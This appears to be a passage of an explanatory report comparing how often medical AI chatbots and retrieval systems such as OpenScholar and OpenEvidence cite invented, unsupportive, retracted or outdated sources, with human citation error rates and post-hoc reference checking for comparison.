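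OpenScholar's design should produce a zero, so the F1 score is more informative. Retrieved passages alone raised Llama's score from 0 to 38.0 and GPT-4o's from 0.2 to 36.3. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from choosing better passages. In a test on computer science questions, OpenScholar-8B scored 47.9 with its ranking model and 28.2 without it.

A score of about 50 still means that many statements lack a supporting source. Asai and colleagues think their scoring may be too strict, because it checks each sentence separately and a citation on the next sentence sometimes covers both.

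Retrieval also reduced factual errors. On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 75.1% with retrieved passages. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 61.5% to 75.2%. The developers were testing their own system, but the gains for GPT-4o and for Llama without additional training came from retrieval alone.

### Chatbots and research agents that search the web

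A chatbot that searches the web can still invent sources when the model writes the links itself. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from eight commercial models with web search and two commercial research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. They counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy.

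By that measure, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds. But the measure also counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, which makes the rates too high. A dead link can also belong to a real paper.

They also report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for ordinary models with search. That result depends on Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models.

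A second set of questions covered 32 fields, and medicine was among the worst. In medical answers, 17.4% of links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, compared with 7.1% from GPT-5.1 and 5.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include real pages that have gone offline.

A test with medical papers produced much worse results. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the free versions of five chatbots the abstracts of 40 research articles from four leading medical journals. They asked each chatbot for ten related references per article, with a DOI, a PMID and a Google Scholar link for each, and then asked it to confirm these details.

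Each of the 2,000 references could earn one point for each correct identifier or link, and another if the original article had cited the same paper. Overall, 47.8% earned no points. Grok did best, with 11.2% of its references earning none, and Gemini did worst, with 78.5%. Only 31% of all references had a correct DOI, and 19% had a correct PMID.

The 47.8% could include real papers as well as invented ones, because a real paper with the right title would also score nothing if its identifiers and link were wrong and the original article hadn't cited it. The study doesn't establish how well retrieval works, because it doesn't report which chatbots searched the web. Perplexity, a search product, gave a correct DOI for only 55 of its 400 references, so being able to search evidently doesn't guarantee accurate details.

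Gao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking a chatbot to confirm its references doesn't seem to help, but they asked every time, so they had no answers without the request for comparison. They also mistakenly say that DeepSeek runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Even a system built for medical retrieval can alter a reference. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* describes a tool that recommends cancer treatments and cites papers. The tool cited a real paper whose title describes an analysis of certain stretches of DNA in melanoma cells, but reworded the title to state a finding about them. This is only a metadata error, but someone who reads only the altered title would think the paper had established something its real title doesn't claim.

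### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a chatbot for doctors that answers clinical questions with citations. Its founder says it began with US government material and later added licensed content from publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product.

In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, Jones, Olsen and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of six chatbots to write about four specialised topics in eye care. All 24 of OpenEvidence's references were real and complete. The researchers classed 93% of Gemini's references as fictitious, a label they applied even when only a page number was wrong.

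Finding no errors in 24 references is encouraging, but the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. Although Jones and colleagues gave OpenEvidence the top score for literature support, they also found that the papers it cited did not fully support some of its answers.

The largest comparison was *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In it, 149 US physicians judged pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, without being told which chatbots wrote the answers. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five criteria. Its lead was largest for source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points, compared with 24.7 points for accuracy.

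OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, which came from its own users, and emailed the surveys to the physicians. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, though by a smaller margin, and so did physicians who judged questions from HealthBench, an independent set.

The result for source quality is weaker than it looks. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers with the citations removed, so they could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned. A smaller group who did see the citations gave similar ratings, but the median time per comparison was about two minutes, too short to read many papers. Physicians who rated the same pair also agreed little better than chance on which answer was easier to verify (a kappa of 0.09). The study is good evidence that doctors like OpenEvidence's answers, but it doesn't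 measure how often the cited papers support them.

*Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) compares OpenEvidence with its authors' own chatbot on 50 questions about long COVID. GPT-4o scored the answers on three criteria, none of which covered citations, and the averages were 4.27 and 4.31 out of 5. Feng and colleagues found that language models acting as judges usually picked the same winner as doctors but ranked the other systems differently, which is a reason for caution about small gaps.

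### How often the cited sources support the answer

Stanford University's SourceCheckup project tested this directly, as members of the team explain in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). A program generated 1,200 medical questions from three kinds of source: Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five language models answered the questions and cited web pages. The program then split each answer into separate statements, and GPT-4 judged whether at least one page cited in the answer supported each statement.

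The team also had physicians judge hundreds of the same statement-source pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another, so it was a reasonable substitute, even though it was also judging answers from its own model family.

Four of the five models invented a substantial share of their links. The exception was a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first. Its sources still did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If unsupported statements were distributed at random, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported (0.7⁵). Just over half of all its answers were fully supported, which means that the unsupported statements cluster in certain answers.

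Only 30% of the answers to patients' questions based on Reddit posts were fully supported. Such questions may combine several problems or have no settled answer, which makes it harder to find one page that covers them.

The team's peer-reviewed paper, by Wu and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2025, reports almost the same result for GPT-4o with web search. Later tests showed that the links themselves are less reliable than the result for GPT-4 with search suggested, since every search product that Rao and colleagues tested gave some apparently invented links. A specialised tool, OpenEvidence, did much better on real references. But these tests measured links, reference details or doctors' preferences, so they don't show whether the 30% has fallen.

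### How often human authors make the same mistake

Human authors also cite papers that don't support what they write. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared statements in medical journals with the papers they cited. About 25% of the citations misrepresented the source in some way, and about 12% contained a major error, such as citing a paper that didn't support the statement at all.

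The same two researchers published an update in 2025 covering 46 studies and about 32,000 citations. It gives lower rates, 17% for all errors and 8% for major ones. They found no sign that accuracy had improved over time, so the lower rates probably reflect the larger set of studies.

SourceCheckup's 30% is not directly comparable with these figures because it includes statements for which the model gave no relevant source, while the human studies examined only citations that authors had made. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence, is a closer comparison. In the 2023 test of four AI search engines described earlier, 25.5% of citations didn't support their sentence. That is within the range for human authors, although the questions and the rules for judging support were different.

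Medical journals also contain many wrong citations, so anyone who distrusts grounded answers because a quarter of their citations are wrong should be almost as suspicious of the journals. The main difference is that human authors hardly ever invented the papers they cited, and retrieval brings a model closer to that standard.

### Failures that remain

The Stanford HAI article gives two examples of real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. In one, GPT-4 with search wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source had found no support for that assumption. In the other, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient's chest in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and use less energy. A reader would have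 to know the difference between the two machines to notice the error.

A real source can also be too weak to support the claim it is cited for. Suppose a paper describes eight pregnant women who took amoxicillin for Lyme disease and had healthy babies, and a model cites it for the statement that "research shows amoxicillin is safe in pregnancy". An automatic checker may well accept the citation because the paper exists and its findings are consistent with the statement, but eight women are far too few to rule out a rare harm. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* proposes more detailed verdicts, including "supported with qualification" and "extrapolatory", which would suit this case better than a plain yes. Readers still need some training to choose between them.

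Retracted papers cause a different problem, because they may fully support the claim. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote 93 questions, each asking which study had reached a certain conclusion about stem cells. Journals had retracted all of these studies. They put the questions to three chatbots and recorded whether each chatbot used a retracted paper, mentioned the retraction or invented a reference.

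| Chatbot | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

The correct answer to these questions was the retracted paper, so the error was failing to warn that it had been retracted. ChatGPT omitted the warning in 28 of the 74 answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok in 37 of 69, though the study's text gives slightly different counts for both. DeepSeek avoided retracted papers only because it invented references instead.

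Yao and colleagues don't report whether the chatbots searched the web, but their results suggest that as a system gets better at finding real papers, it may cite retracted papers instead of fabricated ones. Developers can screen out retracted papers fairly easily, because PubMed marks them and software can check for the mark before passing a paper to the model.

Superseded guidelines are harder to handle, even when the system has found the new version. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the models, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. Some of the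 gap was minor omissions, since 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct, but about one answer in 12 was clinically wrong even though the model had been given the new evidence.

Qwen3-4B, a small model that Zeng and colleagues studied more closely, kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the new guideline changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% where it added a new recommendation. When a panel downgrades a drug from "offer" to "consider", most of the sentence stays the same, so it is easy to keep the old word. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% overall but did not significantly increase the share of changes it fully applied.

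A system can also miss the most important source. OpenScholar's main collection contains only open-access papers, so it might include only the abstract of a large paywalled trial, or nothing from it. Experts who reviewed its answers sometimes complained that the papers were outdated or less relevant than better-known work. *Promise or Precaution* describes a small test of OpenEvidence by 11 clinicians in six countries, who rated the answers themselves. Answers to searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than answers to searches from elsewhere. A doctor in Kenya might therefore receive accurate citations to American advice, and checking them would not reveal that a Kenyan guideline exists.

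Finally, a system may retrieve a false document and describe it accurately, such as one of the bogus papers on "bixonimania", the disease that researchers invented. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) studies this problem by giving models deliberately altered medical evidence. One of its prompts requires the model to change its answer if a new article contradicts the existing evidence, and to cite an article for each fact. That is sensible for reviewing real research, but if the article is false, a model that follows the instruction will replace a correct answer with a wrong one and cite a source that supports it.

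### Checking references after writing

A cheaper option than building a document collection is to let the model answer from memory, then have software search for each reference in databases such as PubMed and Crossref and delete any it can't find. This catches most invented papers. The software can also correct a wrong author list or journal name from the database record.

Deleting invented references works badly when a model invents nearly all of them. In the OpenScholar test, GPT-4o cited an average of 5.24 biomedical papers per answer from memory, and 4.97 of them did not exist. Deleting those would leave about one real paper for every four answers, and Asai and colleagues found that most of the real papers didn't support the claims. Deletion works better for a model such as Claude Opus 4.6, which invented 18.5% of its references in the 26-model test. In both cases, the claim the model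 wrote from memory stays in the answer.

Rao and colleagues had three models answer 435 questions and correct their own links using a small program that tests whether a link works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked it or required payment. In a sample of these, 89% either worked in an ordinary browser or were blocked but accessible.

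The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented. It defines invented links as a subset of dead ones, so their share can't be larger than the share of dead links. The improvement is large enough to hold despite this inconsistency, but it depends on the model. The smaller GPT-5-nano used the program but kept proposing links that had already failed, sometimes through 14 rounds of correction.

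A working link may also lead to the wrong page. In the PMID experiment described earlier, most of the papers were real but irrelevant. A model that can keep trying until a link opens may likewise settle on a real page that has little to do with the claim. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement links supported the statements.

To catch irrelevant papers, the software has to compare the claim with the source's text. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes doing this for each claim after the model has written its answer, because answers based on retrieved documents can still contain false statements. The table compares this method with looking up the reference.

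| Problem | Looking up the reference | Comparing the claim with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | Catches most | Finds no text to compare |
| Wrong author or altered title | Catches it if the software compares every detail | Misses it |
| Real paper that doesn't support the claim | Misses it | Catches many cases |
| Weak study presented as strong | Misses it | Catches it only if the checker considers the study's design |
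| Retracted paper | Catches it if the software reads retraction notices | Misses it |
| Superseded guideline | Catches it if the software has a list of current versions | Misses it |
| Important source never retrieved | Misses it | Misses it |
| False document with a real database record | Misses it | Misses it |

Looking up references is worth doing even in a system with retrieval, because it takes little effort and catches titles the model altered or papers it added from memory. The false alarms described earlier are less of a problem here than at a journal, because software that wrongly deletes a good reference can look for another, whereas a journal editor has to investigate.

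### Whether a real but unsuitable source is worse than an invented one

Retrieval may make bad citations harder to catch, because a real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder to spot than an invented one. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a source must also be adequate for the reader's purpose, and that a citation often shows only that the source exists. A reader who clicks a link and finds a real journal article may trust the answer more and stop checking.

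On this view, retrieval removes the errors that were easiest to catch and leaves those that are hard to catch. Retrieval still helps, because few readers look up references to catch the easy errors, and because it also makes the answers more accurate.

A rough calculation shows how much checking would be needed to reverse the result. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of questions from memory and 24.9% with retrieval. Suppose that every wrong answer from memory cites an invented paper and that a reader who looks it up always rejects the answer. Suppose also that nobody ever catches a wrong answer with a real source. These assumptions all favour answering from memory. If q is the share of readers who look up references, the share of answers that mislead a reader is

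from memory: 34.2% × (1 − q)

with retrieval: 24.9%

Retrieval and answering from memory mislead the same number of people when q is about 27%. In Pew's data, readers clicked on a source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary, so retrieval misleads fewer people even under assumptions unfavorable to it. Citations make readers trust an answer more, but this has little effect on the comparison because the answers from memory also include citations.

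Software could look up every reference, which would make q effectively 100%. But correct answers also come with invented references. If a system rejected every answer with an invented reference, it would reject almost all the answers from a model that invents 95% of its references.

A real source also helps the reader correct a wrong answer. A doctor who opens the defibrillator paper can see that it covers only biphasic machines and correct the advice, and she may find a better reference in its bibliography. If the paper were invented, she would learn only that the chatbot was unreliable and would have to start again. A hospital can audit a sample of answers against real sources to identify which documents the system tends to misread.

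This benefit depends on the reader. A patient may not have access to the full paper or may not understand it, and would have to look for a supporting passage after the chatbot has already given a convenient answer. The SourceCheckup results suggest that patients' questions also get the least support from the cited sources. Retrieval therefore helps doctors most, who are better able to find its remaining mistakes. A developer who offers the same system to patients has more reason to check each claim before displaying it.
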